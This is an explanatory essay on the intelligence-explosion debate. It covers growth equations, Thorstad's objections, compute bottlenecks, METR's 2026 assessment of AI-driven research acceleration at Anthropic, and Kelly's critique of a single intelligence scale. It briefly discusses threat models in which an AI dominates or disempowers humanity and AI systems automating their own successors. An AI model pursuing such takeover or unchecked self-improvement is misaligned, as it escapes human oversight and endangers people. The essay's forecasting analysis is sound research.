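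Most estimates also err in the other direction by leaving out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. The equations have a more basic weakness, because economists have tested them on growth of a few per cent a year and an intelligence explosion would be many times faster.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the singularity hypothesis, one of which is that ideas get harder to find. He starts by arguing that the hypothesis needs very strong evidence, because it requires growth to stay exponential or faster until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, which he considers very unlikely on its face. In his view, it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that a few considerations point towards it.

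He adds that as ideas get harder to find, even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds. If each gain in Chalmers's series of machines is 5 per cent smaller than the one before it (10 per cent, then 9.5, then about 9), the series levels off at about seven times the human level instead of passing a hundred times.

He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the remaining tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can build all of those thousands of times faster overnight. Software might have less room to improve than people suppose, since researchers have worked on search methods and neural networks for a long time.

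Physical limits could also slow progress. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Packing them more tightly makes chips hotter, and new chip factories already cost billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to eventually run into constraints like these. Engineers may find ways around some of them, but growth slows while they look.

The last reason is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and others of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil prospecting. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, it could grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially.

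Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, even if it fell short of a singularity. Physical limits guarantee that growth will end somewhere, but they don't show where. In software, at least, the end doesn't seem close. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to GPT-2's performance fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

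The argument from performance depends on the scale used. Chess ratings are already logarithmic: a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. Linear growth in a program's rating is therefore exponential growth in its odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published one in 2025, based on how long a task would take a skilled person. Chan and colleagues report that the length of task AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. This may not be a good measure of intelligence, but it meets the challenge as he set it.

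#### The replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also argues that the two leading philosophical defences of the hypothesis don't meet the burden of proof. He objects that Chalmers's comparison of Alan Turing with an average person comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He also thinks the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers. If the comparison is only about design skill, Thorstad adds, it's unclear that Turing's machines had any, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

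Bostrom's defence in *Superintelligence* takes the form of an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If the system does its own design work, optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, growth is then exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that

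dI/dt = cI²

where c is a constant. This is the growth equation of the previous section with p = 2.

Bostrom gives five reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. Thorstad finds three of them plausible: engineers could quickly improve the first computer simulation of a brain, give a system far more knowledge, or run it on better hardware. But the gains from each could end well short of superintelligence. Humanity already has access to the Library of Congress, he notes, and the benefit has been limited. The other two reasons are that a single software insight might be all that is missing, and that a system might suddenly improve once its general reasoning is good enough to work on itself. Thorstad thinks these two restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

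Bostrom uses history to support the assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. He argues that if roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, then each unit of capacity takes less effort to add as the system grows. Thorstad replies that effort wasn't constant, since it rose eighteenfold in the chip industry, and that doubling the number of transistors doesn't double intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

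Thorstad's first point doesn't support his conclusion by itself. Doubling the number of transistors took eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, but each doubling added about three million times as many transistors. Measured per transistor, as Bostrom's definition requires, recalcitrance fell by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his second point, that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware. Recalcitrance did rise eighteenfold if each doubling of hardware adds one fixed step of intelligence, but Bostrom was nearly right if intelligence rises in proportion to hardware. Neither of them has a scale of intelligence that would settle this, so the historical argument neither supports nor refutes an intelligence explosion.

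### More researchers, the same computers

The main obstacle to a software explosion is probably limited computing power for experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and in a software-only explosion the number of researchers soars while the number of chips stays the same. Whether this shortage stops progress depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate this for the leading AI companies.

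Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Labour and computing power are substitutes if more researchers can get the same results from fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. They are complements if the extra researchers end up waiting for machines. A standard formula covers both cases:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

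F is effective research effort, K is research computing power, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between K and L, which are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and computing power stays fixed. All quantities start at 1, and γ is one half. The last column gives Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion, in the notation of the previous section, where λ accounts for duplicated work and β for ideas becoming harder to find.

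| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 2,550 | λ > β |
| 1 (borderline) | 10 | 100 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 | 2.00 | β < 0 |

With substitutes, an explosion requires r to be above 1. In the borderline case, computing power's weight reduces r by a fixed proportion. A weight of two-thirds reduces r to a third of its value, which is the adjustment that pushed Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. With complements, effort can at most double in this example, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

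To estimate σ, they looked at how AI companies responded as wages rose and the price of computation fell sharply. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing should lead it to use σ per cent more computing power per employee. Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

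In the version that counts raw computing power, the estimate of σ is 2.58. As computing got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose, as happens with substitutes. On this estimate, a software explosion is possible.

The other version assumes that only experiments near the size of the largest current models are informative. It therefore estimates how many such experiments a company could run by dividing its research computing power by the computing power used to train its models. More efficient algorithms don't raise this number, since they help experiments and full training runs equally. As models grew, the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a larger share of spending to experiments, as buyers do when something they can't replace becomes more expensive. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The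 model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinkers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The companies' decisions are the same in both versions. Computing looks cheaper each year if companies are buying calculations and more expensive if they are buying frontier experiments, and we can't tell from the data which they were buying. Adding the size of training runs changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. That is some evidence for the experiments version, though the raw version has better data behind it.

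"Better" is relative, though, because Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research computing power. They took a press report that OpenAI's research spending was a third of its training spending in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed the same over the years, but nobody has shown that it did.

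The favourable estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one differs on the question of an explosion. The estimate from the experiments version stayed near or below zero in every check.

Developers could get around this obstacle by learning more from small experiments. They already extrapolate from very small models to large ones. If experiments at a thousandth of the full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment. A fixed saving like this raises the ceiling on research effort only once, so it doesn't change the condition for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, the ceiling would keep rising. Chan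 and colleagues consider the evidence on computing power mixed and say that more data would be needed to settle the question. Tadepalli leaves this bottleneck out, so the simulations in which both capability and efficiency passed their thresholds don't account for it.

### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

AI systems have learned mainly from internet text and expert demonstrations. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to demonstrate anything useful to a system that is better than they are. Developers have found a way around this in programming and mathematics, where a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts a computer marks as correct.

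The same approach suits AI research. An agent can change a training method, run it, and see whether the model learns faster. A drug takes much longer to test, and the results are noisier. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to stop AI from getting better at AI research, but it could hold back AI's progress in biology and other fields that depend on slow evidence from the physical world. It is also unclear how serious the shortage is. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic improvements let developers get more out of the same data.

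Some research tasks may also resist automation. AI agents might write and run every experiment yet lack the "taste" to choose a promising direction, leaving the work to wait on a few human researchers. If people still do a tenth of the work and can't do it any faster, research speeds up at most tenfold. But better AI could reduce that share to a hundredth, which would raise the limit to a hundredfold. In Tadepalli's model, every 1 per cent rise in the level of technology shrinks the human share by a fixed percentage, so an explosion depends on how quickly the remaining tasks are automated.

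The problem is worse if AI improves one part of the technology but not another. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary computing processes whose costs add up. If the two cost the same at first and AI cuts the cost of one almost to zero, the total cost roughly halves, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Some parts also have little room to improve. Software that already uses its chips at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that sustains itself for a while and then stalls, and they think growth spurts are likely.

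A paper by Tom Davidson and others, which Chan and colleagues cite, concludes, however, that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. That result is theoretical, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the run. This sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, the length of one full round of improvement. That minimum would slow an explosion but not necessarily stop it. If each round took three months and doubled efficiency, the yearly gain would be sixteenfold, compared with roughly threefold at the recent pace. Once rounds couldn't get any shorter, the gains from each round would have to grow for progress to keep accelerating.

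Developers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of capability with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that they lack direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

### How much acceleration would be enough?

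Sharply falling returns to research could stop a software explosion. So could a need for frontier-scale experiments on a fixed stock of chips, or an essential research task that AI never learned. Progress would then continue at the pace of whatever was scarce, which might itself be growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. AI companies can also spend their rising revenue on more chips, creating a slower feedback loop through the economy. Long training runs, and human tasks that disappear only gradually, seem more likely to delay an explosion than to stop it.

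An explosion that stalls can still have large effects. In the previous section's example with p = 1.5, efficiency reached a hundred times its starting level after about 1.6 years, when progress was ten times as fast as at the start. Suppose a bottleneck then stopped the acceleration for good. The same gain would have taken just over four years at the original pace, so the explosion would have saved about two and a half years. But if progress stayed at its new speed, each later year would bring as much progress as ten years at the original pace.

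Thorstad disagrees with Chan and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. He argues against growth that stays explosive through many orders of magnitude of intelligence. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean only that years of advances happen in months, which much of Thorstad's argument doesn't rule out. Falling returns and scarce computing power could prevent that too, but only if they took effect early, and a general argument that all growth ends can't show that they would.

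Thorstad welcomes arguments for catastrophic risk from AI that don't rely on a singularity, but he thinks they have more to prove. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rival projects have time to catch up and people have time to react, so it's harder to see how one system would dominate the world. If its abilities are less than godlike, someone has to explain how it could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, when even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. And if the danger is distant, safety research on today's systems may be useless by the time it arrives. A short burst of progress would weaken the first and third objections, because it would leave less time, but would do little to answer the second.

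## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The bottlenecks in the previous section matter only if AI is doing enough research to run into them. This is hard for outsiders to judge, because the best evidence is data that AI companies rarely share. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR look at a good deal of its internal data.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models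 for the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR couldn't freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of a public index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29.

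The estimate depends heavily on METR's method: other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR settled on a pace of about twice the old one and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. This estimate applies only to "well-specified" tasks, whose results a computer or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, adds that METR's team disagreed to some extent.

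METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. But METR also reported that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that this could change soon, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

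Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even publishing all of it wouldn't have settled the matter.

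Anthropic's public statement was less precise than its private assessment. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in its safety policy. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher one plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

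### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied the work of each researcher by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted parts. The argument works backwards from the doubled pace:

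1. Models improve because of better software and because of more training compute. Training compute didn't speed up, so software has to account for the whole acceleration. Suppose that software used to provide two units of progress a year and compute one. To get from three units to six, software has to provide five, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If the two used to contribute equally, software has to go three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
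2. Software progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power grows no faster than usual, progress rises with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold.

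Tenfold labour here means each researcher does ten days' work in a day. That is better than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate each other's work and need time to coordinate. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain but notes that it fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff that they are now about twelve times as productive.

On Cotra's argument, AI's contribution must keep growing even to hold progress at a steady doubled pace. If AI had given researchers a fixed boost and then stopped improving, progress would have jumped and then gradually slowed towards its old pace as ideas got harder to find.

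### Why staff reports and lines of code mislead

The match with staff reports is weak support, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers use AI on some tasks and not on others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The tools are far better now, and Anthropic's staff have had much more practice with them, but the trial still shows that people can sincerely report a speedup when AI has slowed them down.

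Anthropic's surveys have the same problem. In March 2026, the median estimate from its staff was that AI had made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calculated that a fourfold gain in labour would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, but estimated the true gain in labour at only about 1.55 times. It added that estimates from well-informed employees who had thought about the question were closer to 1.5 than to four. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, thought that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing.

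Respondents may also mean different things by "productive". METR (2026) therefore tried to separate speed from value in its own survey of AI users. Someone who finishes a chart in ten minutes instead of three hours has worked eighteen times as fast, but the gain in value is much smaller if the chart wasn't worth three hours of work.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports but brings others. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the analysis, asked how much extra research this represents. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding. (This β has nothing to do with the one for how fast ideas get harder to find.) If their code output rises by a factor M while their other work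 stays the same, a standard economic formula gives the increase in research output, U:

U = M^β

With half the time spent on coding, eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8 times as much research.

The estimated gain in research output hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other kinds of work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers should be spending less of their time on it, so AI must have made coding much faster for them to produce eight times as much. In one of Kwa's examples, coding is 23 times as fast and takes up 17 per cent of people's time, and research output rises 2.75-fold. If code is a very good replacement, researchers should be coding nearly all day, so a 4.2-fold speed-up in coding is enough to explain the same amount of code, and research output rises about threefold.

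This all assumes that a line of code in 2026 is equal to a line written by hand, which may well be false. Developers in METR's trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor in the middle of that range, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Also adjusting for AI being less helpful with high-stakes code cuts the estimated gain in research output to roughly twofold.

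Some of the new code also does things nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a whole statistical analysis as a sanity check. People may also write more code than is useful because coding with an AI agent is fun. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. That estimate doesn't include AI's help with reading, planning and other work.

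Even this gain doesn't carry over fully to research progress, because experiments also need computing power. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which Kwa uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, 2.5 times the labour makes software progress about 1.65 times as fast, so an eightfold rise in code is compatible with a much smaller speed-up.

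### Did Anthropic also use more computing power?

Kwa's figure of 2.5 is far below Cotra's ten. Some of the gap could reflect real improvement, since Kwa used data from the spring and Cotra wrote in November. Anthropic's code output per person had already risen quickly, from 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 to eight times in the second quarter of 2026. But Cotra's calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that computing power for experiments grew no faster than usual.

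Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably is. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that Anthropic uses to train its models, which is separate from what its researchers use to test ideas. When AI lets each researcher try more ideas, extra chips for testing them become more valuable, so a sensible company buys more or takes them from other uses. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company raises research compute by the same factor. In Greenblatt's model, progress is then

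K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast. Labour contributes 55 per cent of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) and compute 45 per cent. Applied to METR's 80 per cent, this gives AI 44 per cent of the acceleration and research compute 36 per cent, with the other 20 per cent still unexplained.

Anthropic staff gave METR some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as saying they are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Another says people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works.

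The main weakness is that Tadepalli calculates what Anthropic should have done, not what it did. The calculation assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last. In practice, a company has to find more chips or take them from training and paying customers, and both may get more expensive as it needs more. But for AI's share to get back to 80 per cent, the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. Alternatively, Anthropic might have been slow to adjust, but then it would have made less than a third of the sensible increase after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a company constantly preoccupied with how to divide its compute.

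If Tadepalli is right, METR's result can be explained without a tenfold gain in labour. Cotra's first step requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If compute rises at the same rate as labour, a 2.5- to 3-fold gain in both is enough, which is close to what Kwa inferred from the code. The true figure could be higher, because this leaves out Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Only someone with Anthropic's records of research compute could settle it.

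If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, then AI also caused the part of the acceleration that came from research compute. Separating out that part still matters for forecasting, because better software can supply more AI labour on the chips a company already has but can't supply more chips. When 36 per cent of an acceleration comes from research compute, it is harder to sustain through software alone and easier for governments to slow, which is why Tadepalli thinks the argument favours regulating research compute.

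### What AI agents can do unaided

Another approach is to look at how much research AI can do by itself. From 2023 to 2025, people at Anthropic used chatbots for jobs such as writing short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files. The company's agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic says these agents can't yet design and develop a successor entirely by themselves.

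In the spring, AI helped much more with carrying out research than with deciding what to try. Anthropic wrote in April 2026, in a passage Kwa quotes, that the acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". METR found that AI on its own still couldn't make major contributions to the most important parts of training, which suggests that people were still essential in October.

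Judgement matters more when computing power is short, because a researcher who learns as much from one experiment as others do from two needs only half the computing power to make the same progress. Judgement is also hard to test, because a company may have to work on a problem for a year before it knows whether the problem was worth the effort.

METR also tests public models on skills that AI research needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found fast improvement in November, but also found that these skills are getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

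### A single change of pace, or one that keeps going?

All this evidence is consistent with two very different futures. Suppose Anthropic's index, which used to rise by 15 points a year, now rises by 29. If it continues at that rate, it will gain 87 points in three years. If the pace instead doubles every year, the index will gain 29 points in the first year, 58 in the second and 116 in the third, for a total of 203. The first year is the same in both cases, and one year is about as much as METR has seen.

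The research group Epoch AI had already looked for acceleration in public data. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), it took four measures of AI ability and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a definite date. It fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. This is a much fairer test than checking how closely each curve matches the data it was fitted to, because a flexible curve can match almost any past data.

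Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's general index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines predicted them best overall, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch couldn't determine the exact shape of the trend.

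The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't trained them much to work under those conditions. The measure also includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The measures that did accelerate mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

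A pair of lines suggests a single change of method rather than a feedback loop. Developers had begun to rely much more on training with checkable problems, a switch they can make only once. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same change happening later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company has doubled its pace once, at a different time, so the leading edge of AI as a whole hasn't doubled its pace twice.

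This is probably the best alternative to METR's explanation. It would also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers, whose earlier progress was already faster. But METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, and concluded that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up. The two explanations could both be right, since METR thinks other factors played a larger part at the beginning. A new training method may have started the acceleration, and AI's help may have sustained it.

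The details of Anthropic's curve don't settle the question either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its large Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the trend afterwards was still 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. That would be a sign of compounding, but dprkay admits that the uncertainty is large enough for the pattern to be noise.

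Part of the acceleration may also come from hiring and from higher spending on AI use, neither of which can keep doubling. dprkay points out that two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, and that another favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic blacked out. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most doubled their use in about five weeks during the summer, to about $7,500 a day each. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that price, a few more doublings would make it a serious expense.

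The strongest reason to expect compounding is that AI's contribution to research is growing. If AI now provides most of the speed-up and models are still improving quickly, next year's models should help more than this year's. But the research problems will also get harder, and r, the returns to research effort, was meant to measure whether the extra help outweighs the extra difficulty. A year of data from one company can't give a much better estimate of r than the older studies did.

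### How forecasters have responded

METR's result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years and wrote that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's internal automation figures and got a slower schedule, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

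Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and made only minor changes to forecasts that already allowed for fast progress. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its report on Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who changed their mind a lot in November must have misjudged the earlier evidence.

Some forecasts depend on how much AI helps each researcher. In the spring of 2026, Redwood Research's median forecast was that AI would match people at AI research in five years, and it thought this might fall to two and a half years if Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive. Cotra's estimate of tenfold labour is well above four. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times is below it, but counts only help from coding agents.

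## Is intelligence one quantity that can keep growing?

Growth equations and capability indexes represent ability as a number that goes up. Some critics object that minds have no such number. If they are right, it's unclear what an intelligence explosion would increase, or what it would mean for a machine to be smarter than people.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this objection at length in 2017, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He complains that technical people, Bostrom among them, draw intelligence as a single rising line with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other, "almost as if intelligence were a sound level in decibels". That picture makes it easy to imagine intelligence continuing to increase. He compares the line to the old ladder of evolution, which put people on the top rung. Every living species has billions of years of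 successful reproduction behind it, so bacteria are as highly evolved as we are.

Kelly asks how anyone would rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a dolphin by intelligence. Scientists have many measures of particular kinds of animal thinking, but none that ranks them all. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Machines are just as uneven. A calculator excels at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

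Kelly expects AI systems to surpass people in many respects, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a group can run faster and lift more than anyone, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly argues that this is because engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will perform worse than specialists in each field.

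Even if no scale can rank all minds, one mind can still be better than another at everything, so he goes too far when he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

### Better at everything, without a scale

Suppose three AI systems take tests in mathematics, negotiation and planning. The last three columns of the table give each system's average score under different weights.

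| System | Maths, negotiation, planning | Equal weights | Maths 50%, others 25% each | Negotiation 60%, others 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3, 5 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| B | 4, 8, 6 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| C | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Kelly is right about pairs like A and B, because whether A is smarter depends on what you care about. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, A's score minus B's is 5w₁ − 5w₂ − w₃, which is positive only if mathematics has enough weight.

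C, however, has a higher total than A or B whenever all the weights are positive. Its lead over A is w₁ + 7w₂ + 5w₃, and its lead over B is 6w₁ + 2w₂ + 4w₃. C also beats both on every test, so we can rank it first without adding up the scores. It would stay first if someone stretched or squeezed the scale of any test, as long as a higher score still meant a better performance. Mathematicians say that C "dominates" the other two.

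We can therefore call a system "better at everything" without a single scale of intelligence, but we need one to call it "twice as intelligent." We can't tell from the three test scores how far ahead C is overall, or how long a system like C takes to double its intelligence. To draw a growth curve, we have to pick one task or decide how to weight several, and that choice can change the curve's shape.

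Dominance is also easy to lose. If we add a fourth test, memory for acorns, on which C scores 2 and A scores 4, C no longer dominates A. But if the other three tests have equal weights, C still scores higher overall unless the acorn test counts more than 6.5 times as much as each of the others. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for such cases because it requires superiority in virtually all the tasks that matter, but someone has to decide which tasks those are.

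The example also shows that Kelly's trade-offs limit what engineers can build only at a given level of technology. Suppose they can currently build systems with at most 18 points in total, divided among the three abilities. B uses all 18, so no other system they can build will beat it at all three. C needs 30 points, so they can't build it until better chips and software raise the limit to 30. How far the limit can rise depends on returns to research and on bottlenecks, and we can't work it out by counting the dimensions of intelligence.

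### What tests on people can establish

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single general factor, which he called g, contributes to all of them. Other psychologists divided intelligence into several abilities, and *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, reviews some of their theories. Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities, and J. P. Guilford proposed 120. Howard Gardner argued that people have separate linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial, and bodily intelligences, plus one for understanding oneself and another for understanding other people.

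Gardner's theory became popular with the public, but Legg and Hutter were unsure that it would have a lasting effect on professionals. A popular compromise puts g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities below it and specialised skills at the bottom. Someone can have a high g, which helps with everything, and also an exceptional gift for music. So Kelly's observation that human thinking has many parts is compatible with a general factor.

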